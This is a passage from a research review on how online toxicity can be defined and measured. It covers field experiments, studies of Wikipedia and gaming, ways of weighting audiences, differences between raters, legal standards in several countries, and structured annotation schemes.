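| Active minutes | −1.3 (9%) | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 (7%) |
| Posts and comments loaded, including hidden ones | −16.5 (23%) | +0.2 (not significant) | −1.9 (not significant) |
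| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | – |

The last row is the closest to Jigsaw's definition, which is about leaving a discussion rather than a website. Participants entered fewer discussions when the extension hid toxic text. Their posting also showed no clear increase, although the definition given to raters included comments that make you "give up on sharing your perspective".

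Curiosity may be part of the reason. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though this earned them nothing.

But the evidence that toxic content holds attention is not very strong. With more conservative standard errors, the effect on overall engagement was significant only at the 10% level. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, where the extension hid nothing. The three decreases in the table add up to about 2.3 minutes, so hiding toxic posts changed where people spent their time more than how much time they spent.

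The sample also leaves out the people most relevant to this question, those who had already left Twitter because of abuse, since they couldn't see the advertisements there. The people who remained presumably tolerate toxic posts better than average.

### People who receive toxic comments

Departures are easier to study on Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of every edit. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on editors' personal discussion pages in six languages. They called a comment toxic if Perspective scored it at least 0.8 on any of six attributes, and counted the days its recipient edited in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. Since activity might fall after any comment, they subtracted the change among similarly active editors who received a non-toxic one. The remaining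 loss was 1.2 active days on the English Wikipedia and between 0.3 and 1.9 days on the others.

An average loss of 1.2 days could mean that 98 of 100 editors carried on as before and the other two each lost 60 days. Smirnov and colleagues found that many editors seemed unaffected while others stopped completely. On the English Wikipedia, 47% of editors never return after their first edit, compared with 0.7% of those who reach 100 edits and leave at that point. Editors at almost every level of experience were more likely to leave after a toxic comment.

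The toxic comments may not have caused all of these departures. People often write such comments because they dislike an edit, and they may also have undone the edit. A newcomer who loses an afternoon's work might leave even if someone explains the deletion politely. Comments with higher toxicity scores preceded larger losses, which is consistent with the comments being the cause, but more serious disputes probably also lead to comments that are more toxic.

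Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, dealt with this problem better. They studied 4.2 million matches of the shooting game Call of Duty, in which software listens to the players' voice chat and flags toxic language. To separate the effect of toxicity from that of a bad match, they used the fact that some players are habitually abusive. They compared what happened when the same player met people with more or less of a history of toxic language in earlier matches with others. The table shows the estimated effect of one other player's toxic language:

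| Who used toxic language | Extra hours before the next match (after a win / a loss) | Increase in the chance of using it oneself, in percentage points (win / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 24 / 61 | 5 / 14 |
| Teammate assigned by the game | 23 / 18 | 2 / 2 |
| Teammate the player chose to play with | no significant effect | 60 / 69 |

Players usually wait about four hours between matches, so these delays are large. Abusive speech may be only partly responsible, because players who are often abusive may also cheat or spoil the game in other ways. Exposure data were also missing for about a third of the flagged speech.

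The last row resembles Ana and Ben's teasing. Toxic language from people's chosen companions doesn't clearly keep them away, but they very often join in. This language is therefore hardly toxic when judged by whether people leave, but the most toxic when judged by escalation.

Players can also withdraw without leaving. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, lists ignoring the speaker, muting them and withdrawing from chat among players' responses to hate. In Morrier and colleagues' data, a player who mutes everyone and immediately starts the next match doesn't count as having left.

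### How activity can rise while every target leaves

Before these experiments, the evidence that toxicity attracts activity was mostly observational. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 to challenge Jigsaw's assumption that toxicity makes people leave. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger, wider and deeper reply trees. Rathje and colleagues found that hostility towards the other political side was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter. Neither result shows that toxicity caused the activity, because a divisive topic can attract both insults and replies. A large reply tree can also come from a few people who keep arguing after everyone else has left.

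Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same content can repel some readers and engage others. A platform that looks only at total activity could therefore miss the departures. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each spend 30 minutes a day there. Abusers target 20 members, and all 20 leave. The other 980 follow the quarrels and stay two minutes longer each day, so the total time spent on the forum rises.

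| | Members | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the abuse | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| After the abuse | 980 | 32 | 31,360 |

Total activity rises by 4.5% even though every target has left. Any increase of more than 37 seconds per remaining member would hide the loss. If the abusers drive out another 20 members each month, total activity stays above its original level for three months and falls below it in the fourth, so a six-week study would show only the gain.

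The findings from social media, Wikipedia and games are therefore compatible. Most people who scroll past an insult are not its target, so experiments on feeds mainly measure the effect on bystanders, while the Wikipedia study measures the effect on people who received the comments on their own pages.

### Asking people how they feel

Time spent is also a poor measure of whether readers are better or worse off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 people. For a week, they moved the most hostile political posts far down some participants' feeds, where few would reach them. A language model chose the posts using a narrower criterion than toxicity. Each post had to express at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party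 or support for political violence.

Participants reported how they felt at that moment in short surveys inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts than usual rated their anger 5 points lower and their sadness 4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more became angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. Neither reducing nor increasing hostile posts significantly affected time spent on X, so engagement data alone would not have shown the effect on feelings. That effect no longer appeared in a survey after the experiment.

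A longer experiment had the opposite result. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that Perspective scored above 0.33. After six weeks, participants with filtered feeds reported 0.15 standard deviations more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control groups (p = 0.003). The share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. One control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random and didn't get worse, so a shorter feed can't explain the result.

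Filtering also made people lonelier, by 0.34 standard deviations. The team thinks this is because readers often learn from toxic posts what their friends and political allies care about. Symptoms did indeed increase more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts, rather than public figures and organisations.

If this explanation is right, readers may have missed the news in these posts rather than the hostility. When a friend posts a furious, obscene message about losing their job, the filter hides the job loss along with the swearing. Hiding random posts doesn't control for this, since they probably contain less such news. A better test would replace each toxic post with a polite version of the same news, much like the matched messages needed to measure bodily stress.

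The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropping out was unrelated to whether their feeds were filtered. The extension did not filter direct messages, and most of the posts it hid were probably not about the participant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering a feed can harm its reader, but weak evidence about how abuse affects the person it targets.

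The two experiments may not contradict each other, because Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings at that moment, whereas the questionnaires in the 2026 experiment covered the previous two weeks. A post can make someone angry when they read it and still leave them less lonely over the following weeks. Researchers who use distress as a criterion therefore have to decide when to ask about it.

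*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking or adding posts on 9,386 people over six months. One moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up. On average across the five, participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.3 minutes a day more on X. They reported more negative experiences on social media, and their wellbeing didn't change detectably. These averages combine very different changes to the feed, so they can't isolate the effect of toxicity, but they show that changing what an engagement-driven feed shows doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it.

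### Four effects as criteria

Each of these effects could in principle decide what counts as toxic. All four would make mistakes:

| Criterion | Wrongly counts | Wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | A fair correction that discourages a newcomer | Abuse of someone who needs the site for work |
| More engagement | Breaking news or a good joke | An insult that silences its target |
| Escalation | Friends' banter that others imitate | A threat nobody dares to answer |
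| Self-reported distress | News of a death | An insult to someone who is used to abuse |

Engagement is the worst of the four measures of toxicity because toxic text seems to raise it among bystanders and lower it among the people targeted.

Whether people leave is a better measure of toxicity for groups of comments than for single ones. Almost half of new Wikipedia editors leave after one edit whatever anyone writes to them, so this measure would often label a friendly welcome as toxic. It would also miss most insults to experienced editors. If an insult doubled their risk of leaving from 0.7% to 1.4%, 98.6% of insults would not be followed by a departure, and half of the departures that did follow insults would have happened anyway. A platform could still use departures to compare two moderation policies, because over thousands of people, random departures would be about equally common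 under both.

Escalation does occur. In the 2022 experiment, hiding toxic posts lowered the average toxicity of what participants wrote by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, found that toxic language in the game Dota 2 spreads from teammates and opponents into a player's later matches. But escalation can't define toxicity by itself, because someone first has to decide whether the response is toxic, and the result can depend on who decides. When Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments, Claude Haiku's labels and the raters' labels led to different conclusions about escalation in at least 70% of the samples.

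Self-reported distress is the most promising of the four, because it includes people who are hurt but stay, and it doesn't require anyone to label the replies. Bad news also causes distress, so the definition would still need to require that the text break a norm, as Berezin and colleagues' definition does. Researchers would also have to reach people who have left, or they would miss the most upset.

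These studies all used a detector or language model to decide which text was toxic, so none of them shows that an effect could replace labels. Labelling errors can also distort the results. For example, a Wikipedia editor might leave after someone politely tells her that women don't belong in science. If Perspective gives that comment a low score, her departure counts as following a non-toxic comment, which makes toxic comments look less harmful by comparison.

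To define toxicity by whether people leave, researchers would have to start from the departures and find out which kinds of comments make them more likely, regardless of how a detector scores those comments. Wikipedia's records would allow a first attempt, since they contain the comments and the date of every edit. The comments identified this way would probably include some fair but discouraging corrections, and someone would have to decide whether to call those toxic.

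## Whose reaction should count?

Toxic comments drive away some of their recipients, while bystanders may read on with interest. A definition of toxicity by its effects must therefore specify whose reactions count. The CSF gives a message a separate toxicity value for each audience, and a platform that wants a single score has to combine these values.

### Adding up audiences

Berezin and colleagues suggest a weighted average as one way of doing this:

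*T*(*x*, *C*, *A*) = Σ *wₐ* × *T*(*eₐ*)

Here *A* is the set of audiences, *eₐ* is the message as audience *a* receives it in its context, and *wₐ* is that audience's weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Suppose someone posts a joke about deaf people in a town's forum. Most hearing members hardly notice it, but the deaf members are hurt.

| Audience | Toxicity | Weight by size | Weight favouring the targets |
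|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing hearing members | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Newer hearing members | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deaf members | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Combined score** | | **0.145** | **0.57** |

If the groups are weighted by size, the score is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.145. If the weights favour the targets, it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.57. A moderator who acts on scores above 0.5 would act on the joke only with the second set of weights.

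More measurement can't determine which weights are right. Two platforms can agree on all three toxicity values and still disagree about the joke because they weight those values differently. A survey could show how many members are deaf and how many of them saw the post, but not whether the number of people in a group should matter more than being the target of the joke.

Weighting groups by size also has some awkward consequences. Even if the joke were as toxic as possible to deaf members, with a value of 1, the combined score would be only 0.155. Harm to a tenth of the forum, however severe, could not bring the score near 0.5 unless other people minded too. If half of the deaf members left because of such jokes, the same joke would score about 0.105, so the forum would look less toxic because they had left.

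Berezin and colleagues allow audience members' reactions to be weighted by exposure to the message, relevance to it or how researchers sampled the audience, and say that a protective system may give more weight to vulnerable people or direct targets. They insist only that developers state whose interpretation a system estimates. Hartmann and colleagues similarly want the developers of any successor to Perspective to say for whom its construct holds.

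### How much groups of readers differ

The weights would hardly matter if every group reacted the same way. Goyal and colleagues tested whether groups react alike by having three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 news comments on a four-point scale. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in a control pool as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each comment.

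The African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on almost the same share. But the differences went in both directions, so the pools were about equally strict overall. The odds of a more toxic rating were about 4.5% higher in the LGBTQ pool than in the control pool, and the African American pool's odds did not differ significantly from the control pool's.

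Some of the 12% must be chance. If the ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, there is a more than 10% chance that two sets of five raters from the same pool will differ by at least one point. Most comments probably divide raters less than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the 12%. Comments that mention one of the two identities made up 71% of those with large differences, slightly more than their share of the whole sample, which the team had set at about two thirds.

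*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found small differences between groups. It analysed three collections in which several raters had judged each text. No single characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among raters of the same text. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and whether they belonged to the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

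A difference between groups can explain little of the variation between individuals and still affect many people. Suppose a comment offends 40% of one group and 50% of another, and each group has 10,000 members. Knowing a reader's group explains only 1% of the variation in who takes offence, but the comment offends 1,000 more people in the second group than in the first.

Wang and colleagues' language models show the same pattern. Information about raters' backgrounds barely improved predictions of individual judgements, but in models without extra training it reduced the mean squared error for whole groups from 0.263 to 0.230. Personal quirks largely cancel out in a group's average, so the small shared difference is easier to see. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) likewise found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarised toxicity and hate-speech labels.

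### Beliefs can matter more than identity

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts (r = −0.51). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (r = 0.45).

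Participants' own race mattered much less (r ≈ 0.1). On a five-point scale, Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59. Beliefs also affected ratings of harmless posts with swear words, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, which people with more traditional values found more offensive (r = 0.25). A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to milder ratings of anti-Black posts.

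These results make it harder to choose an audience fairly. A platform could recruit raters from every ethnic group in the right proportions and still get lenient verdicts on racist posts, if many of the raters held racist beliefs. It could select raters by their beliefs instead, but then its choice of which beliefs disqualify a rater would largely determine the verdicts.

A detector's scores may also unintentionally match some readers' judgments more closely than others'. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other participants. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), so it is only a reason for suspicion.

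### Predicting what the targets would think

The people a comment attacks are often a small minority of its raters, so a majority vote can easily overrule them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a system that tries to predict the targets' ratings. One model predicts which groups a comment is about. Another predicts how offensive a particular rater would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, using its text, the rater's demographic details and the rater's answers to a short survey about life online. The system combines the two predictions to estimate how raters from the targeted group would rate the comment.

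The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that had no information about the raters. That is a useful improvement, but the remaining error could still hide a real difference between the targets and everyone else. The system also has to identify the targets, and in a check of 100 comments it named exactly the right groups only 58% of the time. The most useful fact about a rater was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, which was slightly more useful than the rater's race. This fits Sap and colleagues' findings about beliefs.

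Asking a large language model to answer as a member of the group would be cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tried this with 23 openly available models and compared their answers with those of real raters. When the models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, telling them to answer as a Black person made the most difference, and it usually made the answers worse for models trained to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 above the average of all raters, but the instruction raised these models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but telling these models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039.

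The models seem to have learned a stereotype that these groups take offence easily. Wang and colleagues' better predictions for groups don't rule this out, because predictions can improve on average while getting worse for some minorities. A platform that used such a model to represent minorities' views might therefore act on complaints that members of those minorities would not make.

Real members may not agree with each other either. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur. Only 21 people completed the task, and the team recruited them through networks of AI researchers, so we can't infer from the study what these communities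 think in general. It does show that members of the same community can judge such posts differently. A group value of 0.5 could therefore mean that everybody is moderately hurt, or that half of the group is badly hurt and the other half doesn't mind.

### What the law asks for besides harm

Legislators and judges have faced the same question for longer, and they have seldom relied on the victim's reaction alone.

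In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an employee who claims sexual harassment made her workplace unlawfully hostile must show that a reasonable person would find the environment hostile or abusive, and that she herself perceived it that way. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that she must also prove psychological injury, as Allred explained in *Supreme Court Establishes Standard for Hostile Environment Sexual Harassment* (1993). The Court called its standard a "middle path" between punishing anything that offends and requiring proof of psychological injury.

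Both conditions are closer to the CSF's perceived norm violation than to its stress, which gives a better result for people who are used to abuse. An employee who recognises abuse and copes with it well can still win her case, although the abuse's toxicity score for her might be close to zero under the CSF. However, the Court was judging a working environment and repeated that an offensive epithet is not enough by itself, while a moderator usually has to judge a single message.

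Australian law does apply to single posts. Under the *Online Safety Act 2021*, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as in force, a regulator called the eSafety Commissioner can order a platform to remove abuse of an adult. The post has to meet two conditions:

- An ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the author probably intended it to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult.
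- An ordinary reasonable person in that adult's position would find it menacing, harassing or offensive.

Serious harm can be psychological and includes serious distress, but the Act excludes "mere ordinary emotional reactions" such as distress, grief, fear or anger alone. eSafety (2024) explains that it is not enough for a person to have *felt* seriously harmed.

A July 2025 case depended on the condition about intention. The activist Chris Elston wrote a post on X that referred to Teddy Cook, a transgender man, as a woman and suggested that transgender people belong in psychiatric wards. The regulator ordered its removal. The tribunal that reviews such orders set this one aside because the evidence did not establish that Elston intended to cause Cook serious harm (O'Donovan, 2025, *Decision and Reasons for Decision*). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) considered the post certainly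 offensive but questioned whether it was cyber-abuse under the Act.

Psychiatrists had given evidence about the post's likely effect on transgender people, but not on Cook. Better evidence of Cook's distress would not have shown the intention that the law requires. O'Donovan wrote that without this requirement, the law would be a "broadly available censorship tool based on emotional responses". The CSF has no such requirement, so it could give the post a high toxicity for Cook whatever Elston intended.

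The regulator has not always used the legal route. Henderson (2026), an Australian politician, criticised it in a speech on the *Online Safety Act 2021* for sending platforms informal notices in hundreds of cases a year. According to Henderson, the full Federal Court found the earlier notices unlawful, and the regulator now makes clear in new ones that platforms don't have to comply.

Britain came closest to doing what Berezin and colleagues propose. Its older laws prohibit "grossly offensive" messages, which is as vague as "rude" or "disrespectful". In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended an offence based on likely harm instead. The message would have to be likely to cause at least serious distress to a "likely audience", meaning people who would foreseeably encounter it. The sender would also have to intend harm and have no reasonable excuse.

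The government put this offence in its online safety bill but dropped it in November 2022, after critics objected that it would criminalise hurting people's feelings. It kept the "grossly offensive" offences that the new one was meant to replace. The Online Safety Act 2023 added narrower offences, including one for knowingly false messages that the sender intends to cause more than trivial harm. Britain therefore chose to keep judging messages by their manner rather than replace that judgement with a test of their effect. Criminal law needs more caution than a toxicity score because a conviction can lead to prison, but a platform that removes posts by score faces a milder form of the same objection.

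### Protecting targets without giving them a veto

Weights that favour the targets' reactions also increase the effect of exaggerated ones. Suppose a post is slightly toxic to a forum's deaf members, with a value of 0.2, but they exaggerate their distress and raise the value to 0.9. The combined score rises by 0.07 if they have 10% of the weight, and by 0.42 if they have 60%.

Relying on the reactions of the people most affected can cause problems even when nobody exaggerates. Members of a strict religious group may be sincerely distressed by a wedding photograph of two men and see it as a serious breach of their norms. If the platform treats them as the people most affected, they can keep the couple from sharing the photograph. The platform could answer that they are not its targets because it isn't about them. That is a good answer here, but in many arguments about religion or gender, both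 sides say they are the ones under attack.

Weighting groups by size avoids this danger but creates the opposite one, since a majority that doesn't mind a joke can outvote the people it hurts. In the town's forum, deaf members would need about 52% of the weight, more than five times their share of the membership, to raise the score to 0.5.

A reasonable-person standard offers some protection against both dangers. It discounts unusual sensitivity, and a judge who imagines a reasonable person in the target's position can also recognise an injury that most readers don't feel. But Sap and colleagues' results suggest that judges with different beliefs would imagine quite different reasonable people. The standard also brings back the kind of judgement that measuring effects was supposed to replace.

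Researchers could stay closer to measurement by taking the median reaction within each group instead of the average. The median would hardly change if 10 of 100 deaf members exaggerated their reactions, but it would also hardly change if those 10 were truly devastated, so researchers could miss real harm.

Another reply is to report the groups separately. A moderator who sees 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9 knows that the joke bothers few hearing members and hurts deaf ones, which she couldn't learn from 0.145 or 0.57 alone. The report should also include how many people in each group responded and how much they disagreed. But the platform has to know who belongs to which group, and members of a persecuted minority may not be safe disclosing this. Fleisig and colleagues found that survey questions about people's online lives can replace some demographic questions when predicting ratings, but such questions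 can't establish that someone belongs to the targeted group.

Berezin and colleagues reply by separating measurement from enforcement. One of their contrastive tests holds norm violation and stress fixed and changes only the platform's rules. The measured toxicity should then stay the same, even if a children's forum removes the joke, a general forum attaches a warning and a comedy forum leaves it alone. This separation seems right because it lets a researcher record the religious group's distress without granting the group a right to have the photograph removed, and lets a platform add further conditions, such as intention, before it acts.

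But the separation is incomplete if the score contains weights that favour some people over others. A platform that gives deaf members 60% of the weight has made a policy decision before any moderator applies the rules, and a moderator who sees only "0.57" can't tell how much of it is measurement. It would be cleaner to treat the groups' separate values as the measurement and the weights as policy. A platform that removes posts automatically would still have to choose weights, but it could publish them so that users could dispute them without disputing anyone's account of being hurt.

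## Can written criteria make labels precise without measuring effects?

A platform that measures reactions has to decide whose reactions count. An alternative that avoids this problem is to keep human or machine judgement but replace the vague question of whether a comment is toxic with several specific ones. The platform asks whether the comment threatens someone, insults someone or calls the members of a group inferior, then applies a published rule to the answers.

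One advantage of written criteria is that raters can apply them to a message before anyone else has read it. The criteria also protect a target who is used to abuse as much as one who isn't, and nobody can get a message removed by exaggerating their distress. An author whose comment is removed can look up the rule and argue that the comment didn't break it.

### Imposing one standard or inviting many

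Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that people who build a dataset should decide in advance whether they want raters' own views or a single standard. *Descriptive* instructions ask raters for their own opinions, so the labels work like a survey. *Prescriptive* instructions tell raters to put their opinions aside and apply written guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs opinions, while a company enforcing a content policy needs raters to apply its rules consistently. Many datasets follow neither approach properly because their builders wrote a short definition and left raters to interpret it.

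Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 60 crowd workers in Britain. Three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

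The short definition described hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. It didn't help, and raters who had it seemed to fall back on their own views. This may also explain why Ross and colleagues got such low agreement on German tweets despite giving raters a definition. The detailed guidelines worked very well, even though the team had chosen only tweets on which earlier raters had split two to one.

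Guidelines also make disagreement more useful. If two raters disagree about how a rule applies, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the team can correct either problem. It is hard to tell a careless answer from a sincere one when raters are only giving their opinions. But good guidelines take a lot of work, and none cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021.

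### Five criteria applied to one sentence

Someone still has to decide what the guidelines should contain. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) drew on law and social science to list five choices that a definition of hate speech should make explicit. One sentence they discuss is "I'm not sexist but female comedians just are not funny!"

| Criterion | Choice to make | Applied to the sentence |
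|---|---|---|
| Target group | Which groups count? | It is about women, so the list must include gender |
| Dominance | Do attacks on a socially dominant group count? | Women are not the dominant group, so it counts either way |
| Speaker | Does it matter who is speaking? | An influential critic could damage careers, but an unknown user probably couldn't |
| Negative reference | Is there a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic? | Yes, it names the group and repeats a stereotype |
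| Potential effect | Is a group insult enough, or must it incite hatred or violence? | It is an insult and doesn't call for violence |

A platform that counts group insults as hate speech would give the sentence that label, while a police force that looks only for incitement to violence would not. Both get a definite answer, and an outsider can see that the answers differ because of the fifth choice.

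Only the fourth criterion is required. "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech by this standard, even if its target belongs to a minority, because the words don't connect the threat to the group. Adding a slur would make that connection. Toxicity includes personal abuse, so criteria for it would need a separate rule for the version without the slur.

Khurana and colleagues found that none of 20 English datasets took the speaker into account, probably because raters usually see only the text. Teams can also leave out some criteria on purpose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) suggests that a dataset of opinions might loosely specify only the target, the reference and the effect.

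The fifth criterion brings effects back into the definition because raters have to judge what a message could lead to. Neither the criterion nor criminal law requires proof that the message caused hatred. Raters may disagree about possible effects for much the same reasons they disagree about whether a comment would make people leave a discussion.

### Putting many answers on one scale

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a sneer from a call for genocide. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 American crowd workers label ten components of hate speech in 50,070 social media comments. They combined the answers into one score on a scale from support for genocide, through neutral remarks, to messages of solidarity.

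They used a Rasch model, a statistical method common in educational testing. In an exam, it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. This version also separates out the strictness of the examiner:

log(*pₖ* / *pₖ₋₁*) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the probability that a rater gives answer *k*, and *pₖ₋₁* is the probability of the next lower answer. The comment's hate speech score is *θ*. The question's difficulty is *δ*, which is high if only very hateful comments get high answers to it. The rater's severity is *α*. A rater with a high *α* is reluctant to call anything hateful, just as a severe examiner is reluctant to give high marks. The difficulty of moving from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k* is *τₖ*.

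Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, *τ* is zero, and a comment has a *θ* of 1. Carla is reluctant to say yes (*α* = 1), and Dev says yes readily (*α* = −1).

| Question | *δ* | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it insult a group? | 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so 50% yes | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, so 88% yes |
| Does it call the group less than human? | 2 | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so 12% yes | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so 50% yes |

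Researchers work in the other direction, from the answers to the scores. Say many raters like Carla read comment X, many like Dev read comment Y, and half of the raters for each comment say that it insults a group. An even split makes the left side of the formula zero, so *θ* = *δ* + *α*, which gives X a score of 1 and Y a score of −1. X is more hateful because its raters were more reluctant to say yes, a difference that a count of votes would miss.

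This works only if researchers can tell a severe rater from one who happened to get mild comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater six comments from a reference set along with 20 others, and spread the comments across raters in overlapping batches.

Under this method, raters don't have to agree as long as each is consistent, so a low kappa alone isn't a sign of bad data. The resulting scores are fairly easy to predict from text. The best model's predictions correlated with them at 0.843, compared with 0.655 for Jigsaw's toxicity score. Predicting the ten answers first and then combining them was barely more accurate than predicting the score directly (0.839), but it lets a user see which answers produced a high score.

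The correction is limited because each rater gets only one *α*. A rater who is lenient about racism and strict about sexism may look average overall, and the model would then correct neither tendency. Sap and colleagues' findings about racist beliefs suggest that such raters exist. If most raters share a prejudice, the model has no unbiased baseline for comparison and gives comments expressing that prejudice lower scores. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree reliably on a biased assessment.

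### Judging what a message conveys

In *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) argue against defining toxicity by its effects and would rather base labels on meaning alone. Words usually affect readers through their form or their meaning, so a rater who judges a message's effect must work out what it means and then guess how people will respond. The guess adds a second source of disagreement. A classifier has to do the same, and its users can't see what pattern it relied on.

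This is a good argument against Jigsaw's question, which asks raters to predict whether people will leave a discussion. It is weaker against measured effects, because nobody has to infer that readers are upset if they have reported it. But it still applies to any model that predicts distress from text.

Their alternative, the *toxic reasoning schema*, splits whatever a message states or implies into separate fields:

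- **Content:** someone is in a situation, has a quality or behaves in some way, and this is negative or positive.
- **Subject:** the person or group concerned, their role in the conversation, and anyone they are compared with.
- **Time:** past, present or future.
- **Origin:** the choice of words, their plain meaning, or their meaning in this conversation.
- **Attitudes:** whether the author believes, wants or intends it, whether a typical person would believe or want it, and whether an expert would believe it.

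"I'll get you fired" is a threat because it conveys a bad future situation for the other person that the author believes will happen and intends to bring about. In "You should be fired", the author wants the same outcome but doesn't promise to cause it, so it isn't a threat. If two datasets define threats differently, researchers can see which criterion differs.

The schema has no field for how the people concerned feel about what the message conveys. Schouten and colleagues left it out because they knew of no category of toxic language that depended on it. For anyone who defines toxicity by stress, those feelings are the most important thing to record. The researchers accept that some toxicity doesn't fit a definition by meaning. Swearing is easier to identify by its form, and a condescending explanation to a woman may be insulting only because of the motive she perceives behind it.

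For ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues applied the schema to Reddit threads in six languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled about 125,000 comments for training, and three people labelled each of nearly 3,000 test comments. If a comment seemed potentially toxic for more than its bad language, raters wrote down its main implication and answered questions about it. The table shows the average kappa across the languages:

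| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Might the comment be toxic? | 0.42 |
| Who is the implication about? | 0.36 |
| Is it about a situation, a quality or behaviour? | 0.24 |
| Is it sarcastic? | 0.19 |
| Is it a stereotype? | 0.03 |

Raters agreed less on the more specific questions, partly because they could have different implications in mind. One rater might read a comment as an attack on a president and another as an attack on the president's voters, and both could be right. When the team examined 47 English comments closely, correcting slips and accepting compatible answers raised agreement on each field to at least 72%. That is encouraging, but the raters had already agreed on the first few questions about these comments, which made up less than a tenth of the English test set. The raters also helped to classify their own disagreements.

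The first question, whether a comment might be perceived as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative, was deliberately broad and invited personal views much more than Röttger and colleagues' guidelines did. The 0.42 therefore doesn't show that detailed rules for toxicity fail either.

GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.77 on that first question, compared with 0.50 for random guessing in proportion to the label frequencies. For 23 of the 47 English comments, it described the implication exactly or nearly as one of the raters had, and for 14 it found no implication. Current models would probably do better.

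In *Modeling Linguistic Violence*, Santana, Pernas and Vanin (2026) propose an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relations, that uses criteria to separate kinds of harmful speech. Hate speech attacks a protected group or someone as its representative, while verbal aggression insults an individual. Toxic speech poisons a conversation, and dangerous speech makes its audience more likely to condone or join in violence. Their proposed software would identify who does what to whom in a sentence and then apply these criteria. It should not flag a sentence about the underrated achievements of women in sport, because the sentence mentions a protected group without attacking it.

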